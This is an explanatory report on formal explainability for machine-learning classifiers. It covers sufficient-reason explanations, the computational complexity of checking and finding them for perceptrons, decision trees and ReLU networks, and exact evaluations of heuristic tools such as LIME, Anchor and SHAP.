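# Checking and Finding Explanations of Neural Network Decisions, and Prover-Verifier Proofs of Feature Relevance

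## Explaining one decision by a set of features

Explainable AI tries to account for the outputs of machine-learned models in terms a person can follow. Many of its best-known tools use sampling to estimate which parts of an input mattered, with no guarantee that the estimate is right. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) cites an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Formal explainability, a branch of the field, requires an explanation to be a mathematical statement about the model, and so either true or false. One of the most studied statements of this type is that a few named features of the input determine the output on their own.

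Checking that a set of features explains a neural network's decision takes a lot of computation, and finding such a set, as far as anyone knows, takes even more. Some researchers therefore use designs in which a prover supplies the features and a verifier only checks them. The main example is the Merlin-Arthur classifier, which is trained with both a helpful and a hostile selector of features.

### Classifiers and ReLU networks

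In the simplest setting, a classifier takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A feature might record whether an applicant owns a car or whether a pixel is black. Features in real data often take more than two values, but Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this restriction in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* because it keeps the definitions simple and still covers a fair number of practical cases.

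The running example is a model with three binary features. It returns 1 when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 3 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The model has only eight possible inputs, so a table can list every input and its output.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
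| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when feature 1 and at least one of the other two features are on. The decision to explain is in the last row, where input (1,1,1) gives output 1.

A model like this, with one weighted sum and one threshold, is a perceptron. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network adds layers of units between the input and the final sum. Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative results with zero. The last unit compares its sum with zero and returns 1 or 0. Networks usually have a smoother output function during training, but as Barceló and colleagues point out, a trained classifier's decision depends only on the sum that goes into that function.

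The cut at zero lets a network compute functions that a single weighted sum with a threshold cannot, such as returning 1 when exactly one of x2 and x3 is on. A ReLU network can do this by computing relu(x2 + x3) − 2·relu(x2 + x3 − 1) and returning 1 if the result is at least 1. The result is 0 with both features off, 1 with one on, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on.

### Sufficient reasons

A partial input gives values to some features and leaves the others open. In the running example, (1,1,?) is a partial input whose third feature is open. A completion is a full input made by filling in the open features, so (1,1,?) has the completions (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Each open feature doubles the number of completions. A partial input that fixes 50 pixels of a 28-by-28 black-and-white picture leaves 734 open and has 2^734 completions.

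A set of input features is a sufficient reason for a decision if every completion of it, meaning every input that keeps those features at their given values, gets the same output as the original input. In the running example, {1,2} is a sufficient reason because (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both give 1. So is {1,3}, whose completions (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) also give 1. Feature 1 alone is not, since (1,0,0) gives 0. No set that leaves out feature 1 is sufficient, because (0,1,1) agrees with the original input (1,1,1) on features 2 and 3 but gives 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore {1,2}, {1,3} and the full set {1,2,3}.

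The set of all features is a sufficient reason for any model and any input, but it explains nothing. People therefore want sufficient reasons without unnecessary features, and there are two standards for this. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. In the running example, {1,2} and {1,3} are the subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and both are also smallest because each has two features.

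A subset-minimal sufficient reason is not always a smallest one, although every smallest one is subset-minimal. If the constant in the example changes from 3 to 2, the model returns 1 when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 is at least 0. For the same input (1,1,1), feature 1 is now sufficient alone, and features 2 and 3 are sufficient together. Neither feature can be removed from {2,3}, because the sum would then be −1 in the worst case. So {2,3} is subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of {1}.

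Terminology varies between papers. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines sufficient reasons as subset-minimal, but Barceló and colleagues don't require minimality. Marques-Silva calls any set that suffices a "weak abductive explanation" and a subset-minimal one an "abductive explanation". Older papers use the term "PI-explanation", after the "prime implicants" of logic. In this report, a sufficient reason need not be minimal unless stated otherwise.

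One decision can have several sufficient reasons, so two people can explain it differently and both be right. Darwiche and Hirth call the statement that at least one of these reasons holds the complete reason. For the running example, it is "feature 1, and also feature 2 or feature 3". In Darwiche and Hirth's own example, which has the same form, a classifier admits an applicant, Greg, because he has property E and either lacks property F or has property W. It also admits Susan, who has F and lacks W. Neither of Greg's sufficient reasons applies to her, so the classifier must have admitted her for another reason. A sufficient reason covers other inputs only if they share the feature values in it.

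An explanation read directly from a supposedly interpretable model can include unnecessary features. Marques-Silva gives the example of a published decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, for tic-tac-toe positions. For one position, the path through the tree tests five squares, and someone reading the tree would give all five as the explanation. But the contents of two of them, the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to determine the output.

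A sufficient reason must guarantee the output whatever the other features are, which can make sufficient reasons large. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, construct a perceptron with 1,000 features in which the first has weight 1,000, the rest have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For the input with every feature on, a sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 others. Yet fixing only the first feature and setting the rest by coin flips gives the same output with probability at least 0.999999. In the running example, fixing only feature 1 gives the same output in three of the four completions.

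The clause also covers inputs that may never occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) ignores impossible completions. One constraint it considers is that feature 2 is on whenever feature 1 is. If that held in the running example, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) could not occur, and feature 1 alone would be sufficient. Including impossible inputs in the definition can therefore make an explanation longer than necessary.

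### How hard a question is

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the length of the question. A question about an explanation includes the network with all its weights, the input, and any proposed set of features.

The class P holds the questions that some algorithm answers in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. One is whether two whole numbers have a common divisor above 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that Euclid's method answers this with a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits. No such algorithm is known for satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. All known methods for it amount to a search that grows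 exponentially in the worst case.

A "yes" answer to a satisfiability question can be proved with a single assignment, which anyone can check by plugging it into the formula. Such an assignment is a certificate, information supplied with a claim so that someone else can check the claim. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check; Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) define it as the problems with solutions verifiable in polynomial time. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula true under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, because one assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", while proving a "yes" seems to require going through every assignment.

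Whether a set of features is sufficient is a question of this second form. A "no" answer has a short certificate, which is one completion on which the output differs, such as (0,1,1) for the set {2,3} in the running example. Running the model once on that completion checks it. A "yes" answer is a claim about every completion, and no short proof of it is known for general networks. A proposed set of features is not a proof of its own sufficiency, though it can be mistaken for one because it is short.

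The class Σ₂ᵖ ("Sigma-2-p") lies above NP and coNP, on the second level of a hierarchy of such classes. Its questions have the form "is there a choice such that, for all responses, something holds?" One example is whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features, where the choice is a set of features and the responses are its completions. In the running example, the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2. Barceló and colleagues describe Σ₂ᵖ as the class of problems that NP methods could solve if they could also get instant answers to any NP question. Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP and NP strictly smaller than Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved either, so calling a problem "hard" in this field always assumes that these beliefs are true.

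A reduction shows that one question is at least as hard as another by quickly translating every case of the second into a case of the first with the same answer. Marques-Silva gives a short reduction from satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula can be true, to the question of whether a random forest ever outputs 1. The formula has n clauses, all of which must hold. The forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the output, with one tree per clause that votes 1 when its clause holds and n − 1 further trees that always vote 0. Output 1 needs a majority, at least n of the 2n − 1 votes, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when every clause holds. A fast way to tell whether a forest ever outputs 1 would therefore be a fast way to decide satisfiability.

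A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class reduces to it. Satisfiability is complete for NP, and so is Marques-Silva's question about forests. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would mean that every question in NP can be answered in polynomial time.

All of these labels describe the worst case. They are based on the maximum number of steps over all questions of a given length, so a hardness proof concerns the hardest networks anyone could write down, including many that no training run would produce. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own analysis. Marques-Silva goes further and argues that problems intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice. He notes that modern satisfiability programs routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. How far this success carries over to trained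 networks of a useful size is an empirical question.

The running example is easy to check because its model is a single weighted sum, in which each open feature pushes the total one way regardless of the others. To test {1,2}, it is enough to set feature 3 to its least favourable value, 0, and run the model once. This shortcut no longer works when a network has hidden layers. In the network that detects exactly one active feature, if x2 and x3 both start at 0 and are left open, changing both at once leaves the output at 0, but changing either one alone turns it to 1.

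### Checking a set and finding one

This raises two problems. The first is to check whether a given set of features is sufficient. The second is to find sufficient sets, preferably the smallest.

Someone who receives an explanation often needs only the first. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers and tells one author that, regardless of content, the paper failed because it had more than 10 pages and a font size below 11 points. The author can count the pages. What the author cannot see is whether the rule is true, or whether some other paper with the same length and type size would have got through. The search for the rule was the journal's job, and the author has no reason to repeat it. A bank that explains a rejected loan is in the same position as the journal. Subercaseaux and colleagues consider a bank that claims a certain percentage of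 applicants with the same features would also fail, and they remark that overstating the figure would mislead the customer and could lead to legal trouble. (A customer who wants to know what to change needs a different object, a contrastive explanation: a set of features whose change can alter the output.)

A supplier could give a sufficient set padded with unnecessary features, or even the entire application, so a recipient may also want the set to be subset-minimal. A recipient who can only check whether a given set is sufficient can still verify this. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) uses the old observation that if a sufficient reason is not subset-minimal, one can drop some single feature from it and still have a sufficient reason. This holds because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If a smaller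 set inside the supplied one suffices, so does every set between the two, including one that lacks just a single feature. The recipient of a set of 20 features can therefore confirm subset-minimality with 20 further checks, each on the set with one feature removed.

These checks do not establish that the set is the smallest. With the constant at 2, {2,3} passes all of them, but they do not detect the smaller set {1}. Ruling out a smaller explanation that is not a subset of the given one requires answering the second question in full.

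A recipient who only needs a correct explanation with no unnecessary features can therefore let someone else search for it, provided that a single check is tractable. Checking is tractable for perceptrons and decision trees, but Barceló and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

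## Checking that a given feature set is sufficient

Barceló and colleagues call the checking problem CheckSufficientReason. It can be solved in time linear in the size of the model for perceptrons and for a generalisation of decision trees. For ReLU networks it is coNP-complete. They describe this result as easy, and the proof is short enough to go through in full.

### Models that are easy to check

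Checking is easy for a perceptron because, as in the running example, each open feature has a worst value that doesn't depend on the other features. If the model outputs 1, that value is 0 for a feature with a positive weight and 1 for a feature with a negative weight.

For the set {1}, setting features 2 and 3 to 0 gives a total of 2 − 3 = −1, so the set is not sufficient. The input (1,0,0) is a witness, meaning that running the model on it once refutes the claim of sufficiency. With a million features, the check would still take a single pass over the weights.

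The other easy case is the free binary decision diagram. It is like a decision tree except that branches may merge again, and no path from top to bottom tests the same feature twice. We can check a set of features by deleting every branch that contradicts one of the fixed values. The set is sufficient if all the end points that can still be reached have the same output.

A diagram for the running example could test feature 1 and return 0 if it is off, then test feature 2 and return 1 if it is on, and otherwise return the value of feature 3. Fixing features 1 and 2 leaves one route, which ends in 1. Fixing only feature 1 leaves a route on which features 2 and 3 are both off, and it ends in 0. The check relies on the ban on testing a feature twice, because otherwise a route could require the same feature to be on at one test and off at a later one. No input would ever follow that route, but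 its end point would still count against the set.

### Why ReLU networks are hard

The problem is in coNP because a single completion with a different output refutes a claim of sufficiency. This argument needs care when features are real numbers, since such a completion might take very many digits to write down. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using a different certificate, a list of which ReLU units are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a completion that matches the list and changes the output, if one exists, in polynomial time.

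The hardness half of the proof reduces a known coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment, to a question about a network.

The reduction works because ReLU units can compute the basic logical operations exactly on inputs of 0 or 1.

| Operation | ReLU computation |
|---|---|
| not x | relu(1 − x) |
| x1 and x2 and … and xn | relu(x1 + x2 + … + xn − (n − 1)) |
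| x1 or x2 or … or xn | relu(1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2 − … − xn)) |

The "and" sum is 1 when all n inputs are on and otherwise 0 or less, which relu turns into 0. Barceló and colleagues build "or" from the other two operations, which works because "at least one is on" means the same as "not all are off". In the table, the inner relu is 1 exactly when every input is off, and the outer relu swaps 0 and 1.

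Since relu(x) = x for 0 and 1, a unit with weight 1 can carry a value to a later layer unchanged. If the formula has no connection between two units, the weight between them is 0. The output unit computes 2v − 1 from the final value v and returns 1 if the result is at least 0. The network is at most polynomially larger than the formula and can be built in polynomial time.

Given any formula F, we can add a new variable z and build a network that computes "F or z". Suppose the input to explain has every feature on, and the proposed explanation is the empty set. The network outputs 1 on this input because z is on. The empty set fixes no features, so it is sufficient exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input. The network always outputs 1 when z is on, so this depends only on whether the other features make F true when z is off. The empty set is therefore sufficient if and only if F is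 true under every assignment.

For example, let F be "(a and not b) or b", which is false only when a and b are both 0. The first layer computes u = relu(a − b), which represents "a and not b", and passes b and z along. The next two layers compute c = relu(1 − u − b − z) and v = relu(1 − c). When a = b = z = 1, u = 0, c = relu(−1) = 0 and v = 1, so the output is 1. When a = b = z = 0, u = 0, c = 1 and v = 0, so the output is 0. The empty set is therefore not sufficient, since setting all three features to 0 changes the output, and this setting includes the assignment a = b = 0 that makes F false.

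Barceló and colleagues' proof, in an appendix, does not use z. They build the network for F alone and run it once on the input with every feature off. If the output is 0, this assignment makes F false, so the answer is no. If the output is 1, they ask whether the empty set is sufficient for that input. They need the run because a formula that is never true also gives a network with a constant output, and the empty set is then sufficient for the decision 0. Adding z rules out this case by forcing the decision to be 1. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar construction, with a block of extra variables in place of z, to prove a result about the size of explanations.

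The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Deciding whether an "or" of several "and" terms is always true is coNP-complete. One layer of ReLU units can compute the terms, and the output unit can check whether their sum, plus z, is at least 1. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

The proof uses the empty set as the proposed explanation, but a nonempty set would work too. If we add 20 features that the network ignores and propose those 20 as the explanation, the question is the same. The number of features left open matters more. With m open binary features, brute force settles the question in 2^m runs of the network, so checking a set that leaves ten features open takes at most 1,024 runs. People want short explanations, but these leave the most features open and so take the most runs to check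 by brute force.

### What an open feature stands for

So far, an open feature could take any value. Other definitions of sufficiency treat open features differently, and the computation needed for a check varies a lot between them. Bassan and colleagues sort earlier methods into three groups: those that set the open features to a fixed baseline, those that require the output to stay the same for every value in some range, and those that draw the open features at random.

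With a baseline, the checker fills in the open features with preset values, such as black pixels or the mask token used to pre-train language models, and runs the network once. No definition takes less computation to check, but the result depends heavily on the preset values. In the running example with input (1,1,1) and a baseline of all zeros, {1,2} passes and {1} fails, which agrees with the strict definition. If the baseline is all ones, every set passes, including the empty one, because filling in the open features restores the original input. A baseline check is therefore meaningful only if the preset values represent absent features.

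Checking a range of values is much stricter. Bassan and colleagues call a set a robust sufficient reason if the output stays the same whenever the features outside the set vary within a given distance of their original values. Checking this is the same task as robustness verification, which means proving that no small change to an input alters a network's output, except that the features in the set are held fixed. If the range covers all possible values, this is the strict definition. If the range is small, the check may pass for reasons that have little to do with the chosen features. For example, if no change within the range alters the output, even the empty set is a robust sufficient reason.

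Continuous ranges also complicate the hardness proof, because the logical units work as intended only for 0 and 1. For example, the formula "(a and b) or (a and not b) or not a" is always true, but the version of its network with one hidden layer outputs 0 at a = b = 0.5 with z off. The first two terms are 0 and the third is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1. Bassan and colleagues needed a more technical construction to extend the earlier hardness results to continuous inputs.

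The third approach is probabilistic. Wäldchen and colleagues call a set δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when coin flips decide the open features. In the running example, {1} is 0.75-relevant and {2,3} only 0.5-relevant. With δ = 1 this is strict sufficiency, and checking is in coNP. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, they show that checking is hard for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of all possible random choices lead to yes. PP includes both NP and coNP, so allowing a few exceptions makes the exact question harder in theory. A single completion that changes the output is no longer enough to reject a set, so the checker has to count such completions.

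For a perceptron, it is easy to tell whether any completion changes the output but hard to count exactly how many do. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is hard using a packing problem. Suppose items have whole-number weights and a bag can hold a total weight of k. A perceptron with the same weights and a threshold of k + 1 outputs 0 exactly on the selections that fit in the bag. Counting its completions with output 1 therefore also gives the number of ways to pack the bag, and this problem is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

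For perceptrons, a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for ReLU networks. Approximating the count to within a percentage requires distinguishing a count of zero from a count of one, and for a network built from a formula, this would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

In practice the probability version is often easier to check, because the probability can be estimated by sampling. Wäldchen and colleagues relax the question so that the checker must return yes if the probability is at least δ and no if it is below δ − γ, and may return either in between. The checker draws random completions, runs the network on each, and returns yes if the share with the original output is at least δ − γ/2. With 2·ln(3)/γ² samples, rounded up, the answer is wrong at most a third of the time.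 For γ = 0.1 that is 220 runs, and an error rate of one in a million takes 2,764. Neither number depends on how many features the network has.

Sampling cannot verify strict sufficiency, though. Consider a network on 50 binary features that outputs 0 on a single input and 1 on all the others. The empty set keeps the output 1 with probability 1 − 2^−50, so thousands of random completions will almost certainly all agree, but the set is not sufficient because one completion changes the output to 0. With little computation, a recipient can use sampling to test a supplier's claim that a set "almost always" determines the output, but not a claim that it always does.

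Another problem with all three approaches is that an input combining some original values with arbitrary new ones may look like nothing the network saw in training. Bassan and colleagues argue that the network's output on such inputs can misrepresent whether a set is sufficient. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a context indicator, a function that decides whether an input is in distribution, and counts only the completions that the indicator accepts and on which the output changes. The worst case is no easier, since an indicator that accepts everything gives back the original question. The recipient must also trust the indicator, because one that wrongly rejects realistic inputs can make an insufficient set pass.

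### Exact checks of heuristic explanations

LIME and Anchor explain a decision by sampling the model's behaviour near the input, so they don't examine every completion. LIME fits a simple linear model to the samples and reports the features with the largest weights. Anchor looks for a short rule that fixes some of the features and for which nearly all matching samples get the same output.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, examined every completion with a solver. Their models were boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees, so their results don't cover neural networks. They wrote each trained model as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, then added the feature values named in the explanation and the condition that the output must differ from the original. Any solution to these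 constraints is a completion that refutes the explanation. If there is no solution, the set is sufficient.

They ran the test on five datasets: adult (whether a person earns over $50,000), lending (whether a loan turns out bad), recidivism (whether people released from North Carolina prisons reoffend), compas (reoffending) and german (credit risk). Each model had 50 trees per class, and they tested an explanation of every distinct input. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it reports, so they set it to the size of a sufficient reason they had already computed.

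| Dataset | Distinct inputs | Not sufficient: LIME | Not sufficient: Anchor | Sufficient and subset-minimal: LIME | Sufficient and subset-minimal: Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

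The remaining explanations were sufficient but contained features that could be dropped. Such explanations were rare for Anchor and more common for LIME, at 20.6% on compas.

Most of the failures seem to come from explanations that are too short. On german, which has 21 features, Anchor's explanations had 2.2 features on average, while the subset-minimal sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues computed had 9.0. On lending, the only dataset where Anchor was nearly always right, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. Anchor's short rules were reliable where short sufficient reasons existed, but it produced short rules elsewhere too.

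Some of these counterexamples are ordinary inputs. In a dataset of zoo animals, a small boosted-tree model classed a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it has no hair, teeth or fins and produces no milk. A toad in the dataset also meets these four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian. The model has one test per class, and the test for amphibians is whether the animal has a tail. The toad has no tail, so its amphibian score is the highest. Anchor's rule has no condition on the tail, so it can't rule out this case. A correct explanation, also found with the solver, has six conditions, including the tail and the absence of legs.

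A 99% failure rate on this test is weaker evidence against Anchor than it seems, because Anchor aims only to find features for which most matching inputs get the same output. A single exception among billions of completions is enough to fail the strict test. Judging Anchor by its own standard requires knowing the share of completions that get the same output, which is the counting question again.

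Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) estimated that share for neural networks on the adult, lending and recidivism datasets, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Each unit compares a whole-number sum with a threshold, so a formula can express it as "at least k of these conditions hold". They translated the network and Anchor's rule into one formula, then used an approximate counting program to estimate how many inputs match the rule and how many of those get the original output. The second count divided by the first is the rule's true precision, up to the program's error. They report that Anchor's explanations were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. This is a weaker conclusion than the table above might suggest, but it means that Anchor's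 own estimate of its precision isn't always reliable.

Ordinary sampling estimates the precision very efficiently when every combination of feature values is allowed. A counting program is worth using when the inputs are constrained, for example to those close to the original input. Simple sampling can then fail because it rejects too many of its draws, but the counting program can still handle these cases.

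In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) repeats the general finding that feature sets from tools that ignore a model's internals are usually not sufficient. He bases this on studies he and his co-authors did, so it is not an independent replication.

The same paper also evaluates SHAP, a popular tool that gives each feature a score. SHAP approximates Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's mean output when that feature becomes fixed, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be fixed. These scores don't identify a sufficient set, so Marques-Silva compares them with the features that appear in subset-minimal sufficient reasons.

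One of his examples is a function of four features that returns 1 on six inputs (0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111) and 0 on the other ten. The task is to explain why it returns 0 on input 0011. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons, found by going through the table, are {1,2} and {2,4}. Feature 3 is in neither of them, but its exact Shapley value is 0.083, while that of feature 4 is 0. Fixing feature 4 raises or lowers the mean output depending on which other features are already fixed, and here the effects cancel exactly. The zero is correct as an average effect, so whether it is a defect depends on what one wants from a score. But it would be a mistake to conclude that feature 4 had nothing to do with the decision, because fixing features 2 and 4 to their values in the input guarantees the output.

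In the boosted-tree study, the solver took less than 0.2 seconds on average to check an explanation exactly on four of the datasets, and 1.33 seconds on german. These models have at most 21 input features, and Ignatiev and colleagues found that computing explanations was far more efficient with their encoding of boosted trees than with an earlier encoding of neural networks. Even with about 25 units per layer, the binarized networks had formulas of 80,000 to 290,000 clauses.

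For larger networks, an adversarial attack is an alternative that takes less computation. Bassan and colleagues use one while training networks to output their own sufficient reasons. They hold the chosen features fixed and repeatedly adjust the others in the direction that changes the output most. If the attack succeeds, it has found values for the other features that prove the set is not sufficient. If it fails, the set may still be insufficient, since the attack doesn't try every possible combination of values.

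## Finding a sufficient feature set when a checker is available

A checker is any procedure that takes a model, an input and a set of features and correctly reports whether the set is sufficient. Calling a checker once per feature is enough to find a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder, even when the time for the calls is not counted.

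### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with the set of all features, which is always sufficient, and goes through the features in some order. For each one, it checks whether the current set would still be sufficient without that feature. If so, it drops the feature for good, and otherwise it keeps it. On the running example, with input (1,1,1) and the order 3, 2, 1, this takes three checks:

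| Feature tested | Set checked | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {1,2} | sufficient | {1,2} |
| 2 | {1} | not sufficient, (1,0,0) gives 0 | {1,2} |
| 1 | {2} | not sufficient, (0,1,1) gives 0 | {1,2} |

The algorithm never has to recheck a feature it kept. Suppose it kept feature f because its current set S was not sufficient without f. The final set F is a subset of S, so F without f is a subset of S without f. Any superset of a sufficient set is sufficient, so F without f cannot be sufficient either. Removing any feature from F therefore makes it insufficient, which means that F is subset-minimal.

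Testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives {1,3} instead, so the result depends on the order. Each check must also start from the set left by earlier removals. Features 2 and 3 can each be dropped from the full set, but dropping both leaves {1}, which is not sufficient.

The algorithm also produces evidence that other people can use. Each kept feature comes with a witness, a completion that agrees with the input on the rest of the set but gets a different output. These witnesses stay valid for the final set because later steps only remove features. Given 20 features and their witnesses, someone can confirm with 20 runs of the model that every feature is needed, without calling a checker. However, no short proof is known that the 20 features are sufficient.

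Checkers for large networks may run out of time. Counting a timeout as "not sufficient" is safe because the algorithm then drops a feature only when the checker confirms that the remaining features are sufficient. The final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. If an adversarial attack is used in place of a checker, the final set may not be sufficient, because the attack can miss a witness.

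### Testing several features at once

A 28-by-28 picture has 784 pixels, so plain deletion makes 784 checks. If most pixels are unnecessary, dropping many at a time is faster. One way is to test a whole block, such as a row of 28 background pixels, and split it in half only if the check fails. If the check on such a row succeeds, it replaces 28 single-pixel checks.

Binary search is guaranteed to find a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. It takes the features in a fixed order and finds the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient together with the features already kept. Binary search can locate the end of this stretch because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The last feature in the stretch must stay, because the stretch is not sufficient without it, and all later features not already kept can be dropped. The search then repeats on the features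 before that last one until the kept features are sufficient by themselves. In the running example with order 1, 2, 3, {1} fails and {1,2} passes, so feature 2 stays and feature 3 is dropped without a test of its own. Feature 2 alone fails, so feature 1 stays as well.

With 784 features, each search takes at most ten checks. Finding a reason with 20 features takes 20 searches, plus a last one to confirm that nothing is missing, for a total of at most 210 checks. The guarantee is only useful for short reasons, because the bound exceeds the 784 checks of plain deletion once a reason has 78 or more features.

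Some features can be kept without a checker. A binary feature has only one alternative value, so one run of the model shows whether changing that feature alone changes the output. If it does, every sufficient reason contains that feature. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call such features necessary. They trained decision trees to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST. The median sufficient reason found by deletion had 22 features, and the median number of necessary features was 9. Many different sets of other features can complete a sufficient reason. One MNIST digit had 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and the order in which deletion tries features determines which one it returns.

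### Why deletion fails for probabilistic sufficiency

The proof that one pass is enough relies on every superset of a sufficient set also being sufficient. This does not hold for δ-relevance, which only requires the output to stay the same with probability at least δ, because adding a feature to the set can lower that probability.

For example, a model might have three features and output 0 when exactly two of them are on and 1 otherwise. The input is (1,1,1), with output 1, and δ is 0.6. With features 1 and 2 fixed, the possible inputs are (1,1,1) and (1,1,0), so the probability of output 1 is 0.5, which is below δ. The same holds for the other pairs, so deletion keeps all three features, and a second pass would change nothing. But the empty set is sufficient, because five of the eight possible inputs get output 1, a probability of 0.625. Smaller sets can fail when the empty set passes because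 fixing one or two features at 1 makes it more likely that exactly two are on.

In such cases, an algorithm might have to test every subset of the current set to be sure that no smaller one passes. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that even approximating the size of the smallest δ-relevant set is NP-hard, and Bassan and colleagues extend this result to ReLU networks.

### How far deletion can end from the smallest reason

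Under strict sufficiency, deletion always gives a subset-minimal reason, but that reason can be much larger than the smallest one. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the addressing function. In a model with 10 address features and 1,024 data features, the address features spell out a binary number, and the model outputs the data feature with that number.

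Suppose all the data features are on, so the output is 1. The 10 address features and the one data feature they select form a sufficient reason with 11 features. Deletion finds this reason if it tests the data features first. But if it tests the address features first, it drops all ten, because the output is 1 for any address when every data feature is fixed at 1. It then can't drop any of the 1,024 data features, since the address might select that one, so it ends with a reason of 1,024 features.

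The gap is smaller for monotone models, in which turning a feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0. Blanc and colleagues note that in these models, a subset-minimal reason for one input is never larger than the smallest reason for the input that needs the most features. If the output is 1, a subset-minimal reason S contains only features that are on, because fixing a feature at 0 never helps to guarantee a 1. For the input in which only the features in S are on, any subset-minimal reason lies inside S, and no smaller part of S is sufficient, so that input needs all of S. In the running example with constant 2, {2,3} is subset-minimal but not smallest for input (1,1,1), and it is the smallest reason for input (0,1,1).

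### The smallest reason in three kinds of model

For a perceptron, deletion finds the smallest reason if it tests features in order of how much opening them lowers the worst-case total, starting with the least. Each feature lowers the total by a fixed amount, so this order drops as many features as possible. Barceló and colleagues prove the same result with an algorithm that adds the most important features first and stops when the set is sufficient. In the running example, the total is 1. Opening feature 3 lowers it to 0, and no other feature can be opened.

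For decision trees, checking is just as fast, but Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete. They reduce from the problem of finding a small dominating set, a group of points in a graph such that every point outside the group has an arrow coming in from a point inside it. That problem is NP-complete even if the arrows form no loops.

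The reduction turns each point into a feature. The points are numbered so that arrows always run from lower to higher numbers, and the tree tests the features from the highest number down. If all are on, the output is 1. At the first feature that is off, the tree moves to a subtree that outputs 1 exactly when some point with an arrow into this one is on. The input to explain has every feature on. If the features in a dominating set are fixed, the first feature that is off must lie outside the set, so some feature in the set has an arrow into it and is on, and the output is 1. If a set isn't dominating, some point outside it has no arrow from the set. Switching off that point and every point with an arrow into it gives output 0. So the smallest sufficient reason is the same size as the smallest dominating set.

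In practice, trees are often easier than this worst case. Audemard and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest set of features that contradicts every path to the opposite output. They tested it on trees for 90 datasets, including trees with over 10,000 nodes, and compared it with deletion starting from the features on the input's own path. In the 12 datasets they tabulate, the two methods gave the same median and maximum sizes, except that the median for recidivism was 14 with deletion and 13 with the solver. Sizes may still differ on individual inputs, but Audemard and colleagues report that deletion reached the smallest size in many cases.

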